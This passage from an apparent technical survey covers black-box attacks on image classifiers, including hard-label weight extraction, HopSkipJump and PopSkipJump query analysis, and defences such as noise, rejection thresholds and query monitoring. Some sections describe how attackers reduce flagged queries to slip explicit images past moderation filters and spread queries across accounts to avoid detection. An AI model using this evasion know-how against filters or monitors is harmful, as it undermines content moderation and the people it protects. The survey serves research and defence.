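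Ito and colleagues found a more efficient way to recover the signs. A neuron's weights contribute to the perpendicular of the decision boundary only when the neuron is on, so the alignment between the weights and the perpendicular varies more on the "on" side. About 50 bends per neuron, which the attacker has already collected, are enough to see the difference. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons. The older method got 337 right from the same bends, even with access to the weights.

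They then attacked four trained networks using labels alone, two for MNIST and two for Fashion-MNIST. Each had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never on. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 inputs, but these were random noise, not pictures of digits or clothes. The smaller networks took about 5 billion queries each and the larger ones about 100 billion, though each had fewer than 15,000 parameters.

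Attacks can also recover convolutional layers. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic design, with about 2 billion queries in 12.65 hours. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so bends from many neurons help determine one set of weights. They also sped up grouping bends by neuron, which took about a minute for 2,000 bends instead of an estimated 847 hours.

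These attacks are still far from stealing a large image classifier. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's design, can send any list of numbers as input, and gets answers computed with high precision. Even a perfect attack of this kind could not recover the confidence scores, because changing the temperature changes the scores but not the labels.

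## What makes following the boundary expensive?

A label-only attack takes many queries, mainly because each one reveals so little about an input space with thousands of dimensions. Curvature in the boundary, random labels and penalties for queries on one side of the boundary can make the attack harder still.

A label-only attacker has to work out the direction perpendicular to the boundary from answers that show only which side an input is on. In *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions*, Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf (2026) explain why, for a flat boundary, an ordinary computer needs a number of queries at least proportional to d log(1/ε), where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the permitted error. The number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with d, and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list of candidates.

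To find the direction perpendicular to the boundary, an attacker can measure the distance to the boundary along one fixed direction, then shift the starting point slightly along each coordinate in turn and measure again. The changes in distance determine the perpendicular. If each measurement is a binary search of 20 queries, this takes about 61,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. HopSkipJump uses far fewer because it only estimates the direction roughly.

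### How many probes does a direction take?

HopSkipJump estimates the perpendicular from the labels of random probes around a boundary point. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, worked out how many probes this takes:

n ≈ C²(d − 1) / (α²(1 − C²))

Here n is the number of probes and d is the number of input values. C is the average cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true perpendicular, so 1 would be a perfect estimate. α measures how well the labels track the probes' movement across the boundary. It is the average, over many probes, of the part of the probe perpendicular to the boundary, in units of its standard deviation, times +1 or −1 depending on the label. α is √(2/π), about 0.80, when the labels are noiseless and the boundary is flat, and zero when the labels are random.

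Over n probes, the signal (the perpendicular parts) adds up to about nα. The noise comes from the other d − 1 directions. In each of them, positive and negative parts mostly cancel, leaving about √n, so the total length of the noise is √(n(d − 1)). C is therefore nα divided by √(n²α² + n(d − 1)), and solving for n gives the formula.

For a CIFAR-10 image with noiseless labels, reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 1,600 probes. Noise that halves α raises this to about 6,400, because the number of probes is proportional to 1/α². The table gives the noiseless numbers for other target cosines.

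| Target cosine | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 2,400 |
| 0.25 | 320 | 16,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 79,000 |
| 0.9 | 21,000 | 1,000,000 |

HopSkipJump starts with 100 probes regardless of image size. The formula predicts a cosine of about 0.14 for CIFAR-10 and only 0.02 for ImageNet. A better way of combining the same probes couldn't help much, because any combination lies in a subspace with at most 100 dimensions. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) notes in a related problem that an r-dimensional subspace contains on average only r/d of an unknown direction's squared length. For CIFAR-10, the cosine therefore can't typically exceed √(100/3,072), or 0.18.

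The attack can still make progress with such rough directions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used up to five times as many probes per round. Each round then moved the image further toward the original, but the distance after a given total number of queries hardly changed. A calculation for a flat boundary may explain this. When C is small, the progress from a well-chosen step and the number of probes are both roughly proportional to C², so doubling the probes roughly doubles the progress.

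Searching a smaller space reduces d, but helps only if that space contains an unusually large share of the perpendicular. In a random subspace, the loss of the perpendicular outweighs the reduction in probes. The spaces without fine detail in Xu and colleagues' comparison do seem to contain an unusually large share. In the attack by Khine and colleagues, the length of the autoencoder's compressed list replaces d.

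### How long should a probe be?

A long probe can give a misleading label if the boundary bends. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting error in HopSkipJump. Let G be the length of the score gap's gradient at the boundary point, and let M be the fastest rate at which that gradient changes nearby. If each probe has length δ, the cosine between the average estimate and the true perpendicular is at least

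1 − 9M²δ²d² / (8G²)

The ratio M/G describes how sharply the gradient can turn. If M/G is 1 and δ is 0.0001, the guaranteed cosine for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.89. The same probes give no useful guarantee for an ImageNet image, because d is 49 times larger. They would have to be 49 times shorter to restore the guarantee of 0.89.

Probes have to shrink because, in high dimensions, a random probe moves almost entirely parallel to the boundary. On average, only about 0.8/√d of its length points towards or away from the boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions. This is 1.4% for CIFAR-10 and 0.2% for ImageNet. A slight bend in the boundary can outweigh such a small movement and reverse the label. Doubling the probe's length doubles this movement but can quadruple the effect of the bend.

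That comparison alone would require δ to shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The theorem requires 1/d because its proof allows for the worst case, in which all the misleading probes push the estimate in the same direction.

Chen and colleagues set δ to D/d, where D is the current distance from the original image. Then d cancels out of the bound, leaving 1 − 9(MD/G)²/8. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' average of 74 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is a rough estimate of M/G. With that value, the bound is above zero only if D is less than about 0.013, much closer than the boundary usually is. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for most images, even though the attack works on them. ReLU networks also violate the theorem's assumption at bends, because their gradients jump there. Where no bend is within reach of the probes, the boundary is flat and the estimate is exact on average.

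The bound also covers only the average of the estimate, the value infinitely many probes would give. It doesn't cover the random error from using only 100.

Probes can also be too short. Binary search stops slightly off the boundary, so probes much shorter than this gap all return the same label. Let Δ be the gap and β the standard deviation of the probes' perpendicular part. With noiseless labels, α falls to 0.80 × e^(−(Δ/β)²/2). (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues print βΔ in place of Δ/β, which doesn't match their derivation.) If the gap is twice β, about 98% of probes return the same label, and the formula implies that 55 times as many are needed as with no gap. HopSkipJump subtracts the average label from every answer, which reduces the factor of 55 to about five.

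To keep the gap small, HopSkipJump searches more precisely as d grows. A binary search takes about 18 queries for CIFAR-10 and 26 for ImageNet. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the number of queries depends only logarithmically on dimension is true of the search. The number of probes doesn't grow with d, so the directions become less accurate in higher dimensions. This loss of accuracy may help explain why the attack was still improving on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

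The original probes are very short. For a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 1, a probe changes each colour value by about 0.0015 of a step on the 0 to 255 scale, too little for an ordinary image file to store. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used probes about 1,700 times as long, which change each value by about 2.5 steps. The longer probes left HopSkipJump's final distances largely unchanged on noiseless networks.

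Chen and colleagues had found that their shorter probe length gave the highest average cosine on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Both results can be right, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues relaxed the binary search along with the probe length and measured how close the attack got to the original image, which doesn't depend on the cosine alone.

### What a deterministic label hides

Most classifiers always return the top label, so the same input always gets the same answer. Confidence is at most one half on the boundary, but the label changes as abruptly as it would if confidence were high on both sides. The attacker doesn't see the low confidence, but doesn't need it to find where the label changes.

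The width of the low-confidence band therefore does not affect how many queries the attack needs. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that training an MNIST network with defensive distillation had little effect on the number of queries HopSkipJump needed. With 2,000 queries, the attack changed the distilled network's label for 91% of images by moving them an l2 distance of at most 3.

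### When the label is random

The width of the low-confidence band matters if the model samples its label from its softmax output. At 90% confidence, about one answer in ten is then a class other than the most likely one. On a boundary between two classes, the model returns each about half the time. A boundary-following attack sends most of its queries into this band, so most of the answers it gets are noisy.

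Binary search is sensitive to noise because one wrong label can permanently confine it to the wrong half of the line. For an MNIST image, HopSkipJump's search takes about 15 queries. If the model replaces 5% of its labels at random, there is a 54% chance that at least one of those 15 labels has been replaced.

The probes also become less informative, especially short ones. With two classes and a slope of k, α is roughly kβ/2 when the probes are short compared with the band. With the slope of 146 from the earlier ResNet example and a current distance of 0.13, reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 330 billion queries with HopSkipJump's original probes and about 115,000 with the longer ones. Doubling the temperature halves k, so it roughly quadruples the number of probes needed. Temperature has no such effect when the model always returns its top label.

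PopSkipJump is a version of HopSkipJump for random labels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe the probability of getting the original label, at a point x along the line from the altered image (x = 0) to the original (x = 1), as

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + e^(−4s(x − z)))

This is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Its centre, z, is the point where the original label has a probability of one half. The chance of a flipped answer even far from the boundary is ε, and the steepness s is the curve's slope at the centre when ε is zero. A two-class softmax with a constant slope has exactly this shape, with ε = 0. When ε = 0 and s is infinite, the curve describes an ordinary classifier, whose label switches abruptly. The researchers plotted the real probabilities along search lines and found this shape for almost all the images they checked. The curves were steeper on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

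PopSkipJump replaces binary search with a search that tolerates wrong answers:

1. It starts by treating many combinations of z, s and ε as equally plausible.
2. It sends the query whose answer should reveal the most about them, updates their plausibility and repeats.
3. It stops when more searching would save fewer probes than it costs in queries.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate α, then sends enough probes to match the cosine HopSkipJump would get from noiseless labels.

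The researchers tested this on 500 MNIST images, replacing a fixed share of the network's labels with other labels chosen at random. The distances are median l2 distances, scaled by image size.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of 3 answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

With 5% of labels replaced, HopSkipJump's median perturbation rose from 0.006 to 0.022, while PopSkipJump's stayed at 0.006. Making each query three times and taking the majority label helped HopSkipJump, but it then needed more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump. The Boundary Attack did far worse, with a median more than 30 times as large at 5% noise.

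PopSkipJump's median query total rose from 14,270 without noise to 17,856 at 5% noise and 17,931 at 10%, increases of 25% and 26%. If every replaced label misled the attack, the formula would predict 23% and 56% more probes. The increase at 10% noise may be smaller than predicted because the noise usually replaces a wrong label with another wrong label, which makes no difference to an untargeted attack.

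Other kinds of randomness require many more queries. PopSkipJump was also tested on networks that sampled labels from the softmax output at various temperatures, switched off random units, added noise to the input, or randomly cropped and resized it. After the same number of rounds, its distances were close to those HopSkipJump reached on the network without randomness, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But at high noise levels, an attack could take a million queries per image.

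With noise of this kind, an attacker needs more queries to find the boundary, but can still find it as long as one label is more likely on one side and less likely on the other. Random labels can even provide information that deterministic labels don't. If a model samples its label from its softmax output, an attacker can send the same input 10,000 times, count how often each label comes back and estimate a confidence of 0.9 to within about 0.006.

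Some classifiers take a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, which makes the label random mainly where the vote is close. According to *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022), this randomness can make binary search stop too far from the boundary, though it doesn't in itself spoil the estimate of the perpendicular. HopSkipJump sometimes crashed because all its probes returned the same label. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with another voting classifier and made the search less precise. On MNIST, the attack then changed the label within an l2 distance of 3 for 93% of images, using 2,000 queries.

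### When some queries cost more

Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 25,000 queries would take only about 14 minutes. A service that bans users for submitting certain images is a bigger obstacle than this rate limit, and such bans can make one attack much riskier than another that uses the same number of queries.

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of an attacker trying to get an explicit image past a social network's filter. About half of an ordinary attack's queries fall on the original image's side of the boundary, and the filter flags every one of them. If the network suspends accounts after ten violations, the attacker loses an account after about 20 queries.

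One paper gives a flagged query a weight of c and any other query a weight of 1, then adapts existing attacks to reduce the total weight. Its search starts from the unflagged end of the line and repeatedly tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way along the remaining interval. With c = 1,000, an unflagged answer rules out only about a thousandth of the interval, but a flagged one narrows the search to that thousandth. In a test on 100 ImageNet images, the total weight for ordinary binary search was about 2.5 times as high.

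They also move the centre of the probes into the unflagged region and give the rarer flagged answers more weight. For a flat boundary and c = 1,000, their formula gives a best split of about 99.6% unflagged probes. Matching the accuracy of 100 evenly split probes then takes about 1,800 probes, only about seven of them flagged. If each flagged probe counts as 1,000 unflagged ones, the total falls from about 50,000 to 9,000. With c = 2, the best split lowers the total by only about 5%.

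The table shows median l2 distances for one of the tested ImageNet networks, before and after both changes. The total budgets were 10,000, 15,000, 150,000 and 250,000, from left to right.

| Attack | c = 2 | c = 5 | c = 100 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree (search only) | 4.09 → 3.45 | 5.19 → 3.52 | 5.21 → 3.80 | 17.49 → 7.59 |
| HopSkipJump | 2.24 → 2.13 | 2.77 → 2.39 | 4.66 → 2.16 | 23.72 → 12.28 |
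| GeoDA | 2.80 → 2.93 | 3.21 → 2.80 | 4.02 → 2.11 | 10.80 → 5.78 |
| CGBA | 1.21 → 1.15 | 1.42 → 1.33 | 2.22 → 1.58 | 9.97 → 6.23 |

At the two higher cost ratios, the changes shortened the perturbations by 27% to 61% across this network and a vision transformer. Moving the probes generally helped more than changing the search, because attacks that estimate a perpendicular use most of their queries for probes. But a cost ratio of 1,000 remained a serious obstacle. The budget of 250,000 allowed at most 250 flagged queries, and HopSkipJump's distance was still nearly six times its distance at a ratio of 100.

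An earlier method by Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by sending as many unflagged ones as needed. Salmani and colleagues estimate that it sends about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If each account allowed ten violations, those 100 flagged queries would use up ten accounts. If the attacker also had to open a new account after every 2,400 posts, which Salmani and colleagues cite as X's daily limit, the million unflagged queries would use up about 400 accounts.

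## Can a defender use low confidence as a warning?

A run of low-confidence queries is a good sign that someone is tracing a decision boundary, but low confidence is a poor test of whether a single input is adversarial. A boundary-following attack has to send most of its queries close to a boundary, where confidence is about one half or lower. The adversarial example only has to be on the wrong side of the boundary, and it can be far enough past it to get high confidence.

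In a typical round of HopSkipJump, most queries would be in the low-confidence band. Suppose its binary search starts on a line of length 10 that crosses the boundary at right angles, and the band where confidence is below 90% is 0.03 wide, as it was near one image for an ordinary ResNet. The search needs about nine queries to narrow the crossing to that width. The remaining nine or so, and all 100 probes around the boundary point, fall inside the band and make up more than 90% of the round's queries.

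Ordinary inputs fall in the low-confidence band around a boundary much less often. Many are close to a boundary but usually still outside the band. If a network's average confidence is 0.95, at most 10% of inputs can have a confidence of 0.5 or less, because each of those falls short of 1 by at least 0.5, ten times the average shortfall of 0.05. For a network that averages 0.76, about the accuracy of an older ImageNet model, the limit is 48%.

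### Adding noise when confidence is low

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, based a defence on this difference. If the confidence is above a threshold, the classifier answers normally. Otherwise, the defence adds a separate random number to each softmax output and returns either the altered scores or the label with the highest altered score. The random numbers have a mean of zero, and their standard deviation was 0.1 in the main tests.

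The effect on the label depends on the number of classes. With two classes tied near 0.5, the noise makes either label equally likely. When the scores are 0.55 and 0.45, the noise reverses the label 24% of the time, and at 0.6 and 0.4, only 8% of the time. With 1,000 classes, the largest of 1,000 such random numbers is typically about 0.32, so noise alone can lift an irrelevant class above a top score of 0.3, and the returned label often has nothing to do with the image.

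On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.3 reduced the success rate of all eight targeted attacks tested to between 0% and 8%. It lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network. Thresholds above 0.6 lowered accuracy by nearly 5 points. The table includes the weaker results, with the two thresholds for each test in brackets.

| Test | Attack | No defence | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
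|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, targeted (0.1, 0.3) | NES, score-based | 100% | 69% | 8% |
| ImageNet, targeted (0.1, 0.3) | HopSkipJump | 100% | 34% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted (0.5, 0.7) | SimBA, score-based | 97% | 23% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted (0.5, 0.7) | HopSkipJump | 100% | 18% | 7% |
| ImageNet, untargeted (0.3, 0.4) | Square Attack | 100% | 38% | 30% |
| ImageNet, untargeted (0.3, 0.4) | SimBA, score-based | 100% | 96% | 0% |
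| MNIST, untargeted (0.5, 0.7) | Square Attack | 92% | 89% | 10% |

Against untargeted attacks, the 0.3 threshold was much less reliable. It barely affected SimBA, though a threshold of 0.4 stopped it completely. At a threshold of 0.6, which lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, Square Attack still succeeded on 15% of images. The ImageNet attacks used only 100 images, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

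With a threshold of 0.3, the defence can easily miss a two-way tie. If two classes have outputs of 0.45 each, the image is exactly on a decision boundary, but the defence adds no noise. It acts on a two-way tie only if the other 998 classes together hold at least 40% of the probability. SimBA may have done so well at 0.3 because it crossed most boundaries at a confidence between 0.3 and 0.4.

### How much do these results prove?

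In their main tests, Aithal and Li ran the attacks' original code with default settings. They also tried larger query budgets and different step sizes, which made little difference. Even with budgets of up to 10 billion queries, no attack in the larger-budget test succeeded more than 12% of the time. But a larger budget doesn't help an attack that treats every random label as correct, and they didn't test an attack designed to handle random labels.

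The measure of success also makes some results hard to interpret. In the main targeted tests, an attack succeeded if its final image had the target label, no matter how much the image had changed. A targeted label-only attack starts from an image that already has that label, so it could normally score 100% by returning its starting image. A score of 0% shows that the noise disrupted the attack, but doesn't show that the target label was unreachable.

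The same measure makes a comparison with adversarial training uninformative, because it ignores how much the attacker changes the image, and adversarial training is meant to force larger changes. HopSkipJump scored 100% against every adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a listed result and 7% against Boundary Defense. The untargeted tests did limit the size of the change, and Boundary Defense looked weaker in them.

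PopSkipJump gives another reason for doubt, because it worked against networks that sampled their labels from the softmax output. Near a two-way tie, Boundary Defense is less random than those networks, because the probability of a given label changes about 5.6 times as fast with the logit margin as it does under softmax sampling. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not test PopSkipJump on Boundary Defense, whose nearly random labels on ImageNet could make the attack harder.

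Two later papers found much weaker protection from a variant of the defence. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested five score-based attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 using the variant. The attacks succeeded on 71% to 88% of images, and the variant lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) found that Square Attack succeeded on 84% of images with at most 1,000 queries per image. Both papers describe the variant as noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the logits and mention no confidence threshold, so these results don't directly test the original method.

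### Noise on the input

A defender can make answers random near a boundary without checking the confidence. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added a little random noise to every image before classifying it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 1, its component perpendicular to a flat boundary also has a standard deviation of 0.01. An image 0.1 from the boundary is then ten standard deviations away and almost never changes label, while an image 0.005 away changes label about 31% of the time. This noise hides the effect of HopSkipJump's very short original probes, though PopSkipJump made progress against it with longer probes and extra queries.

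| Standard deviation of noise | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 76.1% |
| 0.001 | 91.3% | 76.1% |
| 0.01 | 90.6% | 75.5% |
| 0.02 | 87.6% | 73.9% |

The accuracy loss for honest users is small at first but grows quickly as noise increases. Doubling the noise from 0.01 to 0.02 raised the loss on CIFAR-10 from 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points. The noise sometimes changes the answer an honest user gets because real boundaries bend and some images are very close to them.

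### Refusing to answer

A simpler policy is to reject any input whose confidence is below a threshold, or send it to a person. This catches the smallest adversarial examples, because the nearest point with a different label is at the boundary, where confidence can't exceed one half. But an attacker can move the input further past the boundary to raise the confidence. With two classes and a slope of 20 per unit of distance, confidence reaches 99% only 4.60/20 = 0.23 beyond the boundary. With the slope of 146 measured near one image for an ordinary ResNet, that distance is 0.03.

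If the slope is constant, the threshold at most doubles the change an attacker needs. Let b be the distance from the boundary at which confidence reaches the threshold, and d the distance from the original image to the boundary. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker has to change the image by a distance of d + b instead of d. The classifier accepts the original image only if b is no larger than d, so d + b is at most 2d.

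Raising the temperature doesn't avoid this limit. It widens the band, so an adversarial example has to go further past the boundary to reach 99% confidence, but ordinary images also have to be further from the boundary to be accepted. With two classes, a defender who lowers the threshold to accept the same ordinary images as before also accepts the same adversarial ones.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, proved a related result for two classes and boundaries of any shape. Suppose an attacker can change an input by up to ε, and the classifier rejects everything within ε/2 of its boundary. The classifier then fails on no more inputs than it would without rejection against an attacker limited to changes of ε/2. It fails on an input if it rejects the unchanged input, or if it accepts the input or a changed version of it with a wrong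 label.

Under that guarantee, rejecting a changed input never counts as a failure. If rejecting an input changed by at most ε/4 does count as a failure, the best version of the rule rejects inputs within 3ε/8 of the boundary, and it fails only on inputs where the original classifier fails under changes of up to 5ε/8. Both results use the true distance to the boundary. A confidence threshold can imitate the rule only if confidence ranks inputs by distance, as it roughly does in many adversarially trained networks.

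### High-confidence adversarial examples

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, explain why adversarial training should make confident mistakes rarer. It reduces the largest cross-entropy loss an attacker can cause within a chosen distance. If a changed image gets a wrong label with confidence p, the correct class has an output of at most 1 − p, so the loss is at least −ln(1 − p). Let ε now stand for the average of the largest loss over new images. The share of images with a wrong label of confidence p or more within that distance can then be at most

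ε / (−ln(1 − p))

If ε is 0.5, the limit is 72% for mistakes with at least 50% confidence, 22% for at least 90% and 11% for at least 99%. Training controls ε only approximately, because it uses a limited set of images and an imperfect search for the worst change. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect fewer confident mistakes but doesn't guarantee this for a particular network.

To test this, the researchers took 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that each network labelled correctly. They used the network's weights to search for changes to each image that would produce a wrong label with the highest confidence they could achieve, then applied a threshold. The first column of numbers gives the largest permitted change to any colour value, on a scale of 0 to 1.

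| Network | Largest change | Fooled, no threshold | Fooled, 0.90 | Fooled, 0.99 | Ordinary images kept, 0.90 | Ordinary images kept, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% | 90.0% | 75.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% | 90.0% | 76.5% |
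| Ordinary | 0.010 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 97.2% | 92.6% |

The attack fooled the ordinary network on nearly every image, even with a confidence threshold of 0.99. For the adversarially trained network, a threshold of 0.90 removed four fifths of the successful attacks at the smallest distance, but only about a seventh at the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that the search used during training explores such a large neighbourhood poorly, and that requiring correct, confident labels throughout it may be too strict.

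Text classifiers give mixed results as well. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined seven systems that choose from a fixed list of answers and report a probability for each. It concludes that a confidence threshold doesn't reliably screen out manipulated inputs. In one example, two versions of the same system gave a wrong answer with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.85 would have sent both cases to a person, but one of 0.75 would have let both through.

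The attacks in that study stopped once they produced the chosen wrong answer and did not try to raise its probability further. A threshold could therefore do worse against an attacker who knew about it. The altered texts were also not close copies of the originals, so the calculations about small distances for images don't apply to them.

### Distorting the scores

Several defences published in 2026 keep the label but change the scores returned with it. They target score-based attacks. Because they don't move the decision boundary, they do nothing against label-only attacks, as Dashtbani and colleagues and *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) both point out.

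Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by a new random number for each query, usually between 0.5 and 10, which is the same as choosing a random temperature. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the unscaled confidence is 0.67, but the defence can return anything from 0.51 to 0.99995. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 60%. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, the attacker averaged ten answers per input, which raised the attack's success rate against the defence from 40% to 55%.

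The Gradient Confusion Defense by Javeri and colleagues uses the network's gradients, not randomness, to choose scores for each query that point the attacker in a misleading direction. In tests with at most 1,000 queries per image, it cut Square Attack's success rate from 99% to 31% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and from 98% to 34% on an ImageNet vision transformer. An older defence called AAA did better on the transformer, cutting the rate to 27%.

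Attackers who know how a defence works have weakened earlier methods of this kind, including AAA. Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to resist such attackers. They tested it against four versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that each network had labelled correctly. In the worst case for each network, the defence kept between 61% and 81% of the labels correct. Without a defence, the standard attack left between 2% and 15% correct.

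This method changes the logit margin according to where it falls within intervals of length 6, switching between two rules every 0.12 units. With the settings used in those tests, a margin of 5.0 becomes 0.3 and a margin of 5.1 becomes about 5.4. In a two-class classifier, nearly identical inputs with 99.3% and 99.4% confidence would have reported confidences of 57% and 99.5%. An input almost exactly on the boundary would have a reported margin of about 1.8, or 86% confidence, so the returned score no longer shows which inputs are near the boundary.

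Honest users receive the same distorted scores. Random Logit Scaling raised the calibration error of a CIFAR-10 network from 0.027 to 0.040 with its usual range, and to 0.045 with a wider one. The Gradient Confusion Defense changed ImageNet scores by an average of 0.58, summed over all classes, which is like moving 0.29 of the probability from some classes to others. The 0.58 is above the intended limit of 0.5, perhaps because the method rescales the scores after choosing them.

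A defender who distorts the scores can keep the originals on the server and still use low confidence as a warning. But a user who wants to send uncertain cases to a person has only the distorted scores.

### Watching a sequence of queries

One low-confidence query is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose one query in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and 80% of attack queries and 5% of honest queries fall in the low-confidence band. If the defender raised an alarm for every query in the band, only 1.6% of the alarms would be for attack queries.

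A sequence of queries gives much stronger evidence. At the same rates, a rule that flags any user with at least ten low-confidence queries out of 20 would catch 99.9% of attackers but only about one honest user in 90 million, if each query were independent of the others. Real queries are less independent, but the difference between the two groups could still be large.

A defender can also look for similar queries. HopSkipJump sends 100 or more slightly different copies of an image in every round, which few honest users would do. Byun and colleagues note that many similar images can make an administrator suspicious. This check doesn't use confidence scores, so it also works where the confidence at a tie between classes is above the threshold or where unfamiliar inputs get high confidence.

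Monitoring works well with defences that add randomness, because an attacker who repeats queries to average out the noise has to send more of them, and the repetition makes the attack easier to notice. Fu and colleagues describe detecting attacks from past queries as a separate line of work, which forces attackers to reduce the number of queries rather than the time an attack takes.

Some attacks leave too little evidence to detect. Birur and colleagues tested text attacks that needed a median of 17 to 72 queries per success, depending on the system. They warn that 60 queries spread over a day can look like normal use. An attacker can also split queries across accounts. If the attacker prepares the adversarial example on a different model, the target may receive only one query.

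### Honest users with hard inputs

A small average loss of accuracy can hide a large loss for a few people. Suppose a network correctly classifies a quarter of the ImageNet images that fall below Boundary Defense's threshold, and the noise makes three quarters of those correct answers wrong. If overall accuracy fell by one percentage point, the defense would be adding noise to the answers for about 5% of all images. A user who sent the same difficult image twice could get two unrelated labels.

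Aithal and Li's analysis, which suggests that these images have very little accuracy to lose, is inconsistent with its own assumption. They conclude that with 1,000 classes, a network is nearly always wrong if the correct class has an output below 0.32. But they also assume that no wrong class has more than an equal share of the remaining probability. If the correct class has an output of 0.3, that share is 0.0007, so the network would always be right. Their formula gives the opposite result because it assigns about half of the remaining probability to a single wrong class. The measured accuracy losses don't depend on this analysis.

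Rejecting low-confidence inputs affects more people than noise does. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a confidence threshold of 0.90 rejected 10% to 13% of the ordinary images that the adversarially trained network had labelled correctly, and a threshold of 0.99 rejected about a quarter. The tests left out images that the network mislabelled, which would have been useful to reject.

An attacker can also do harm by triggering rejections. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues examined a classifier that rejected only 1.8% of unaltered MNIST digits, but for 99.3% of the test digits, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1, would trigger a rejection. They give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to read a slightly altered speed limit sign and needs a person to step in. Birur and colleagues say that tests of a confidence threshold should count the extra work that attacks create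 for human reviewers.

Hard inputs also tend to come from the same users. A clinic with an unusual scanner might have half its images in the low-confidence band every day. The rule that flags at least ten low-confidence queries out of 20 would flag the clinic 59% of the time, but would almost never flag a typical user. If the rule also required the queries to be near-copies of one another, it would avoid flagging most such users, because a clinic sends scans of different patients.
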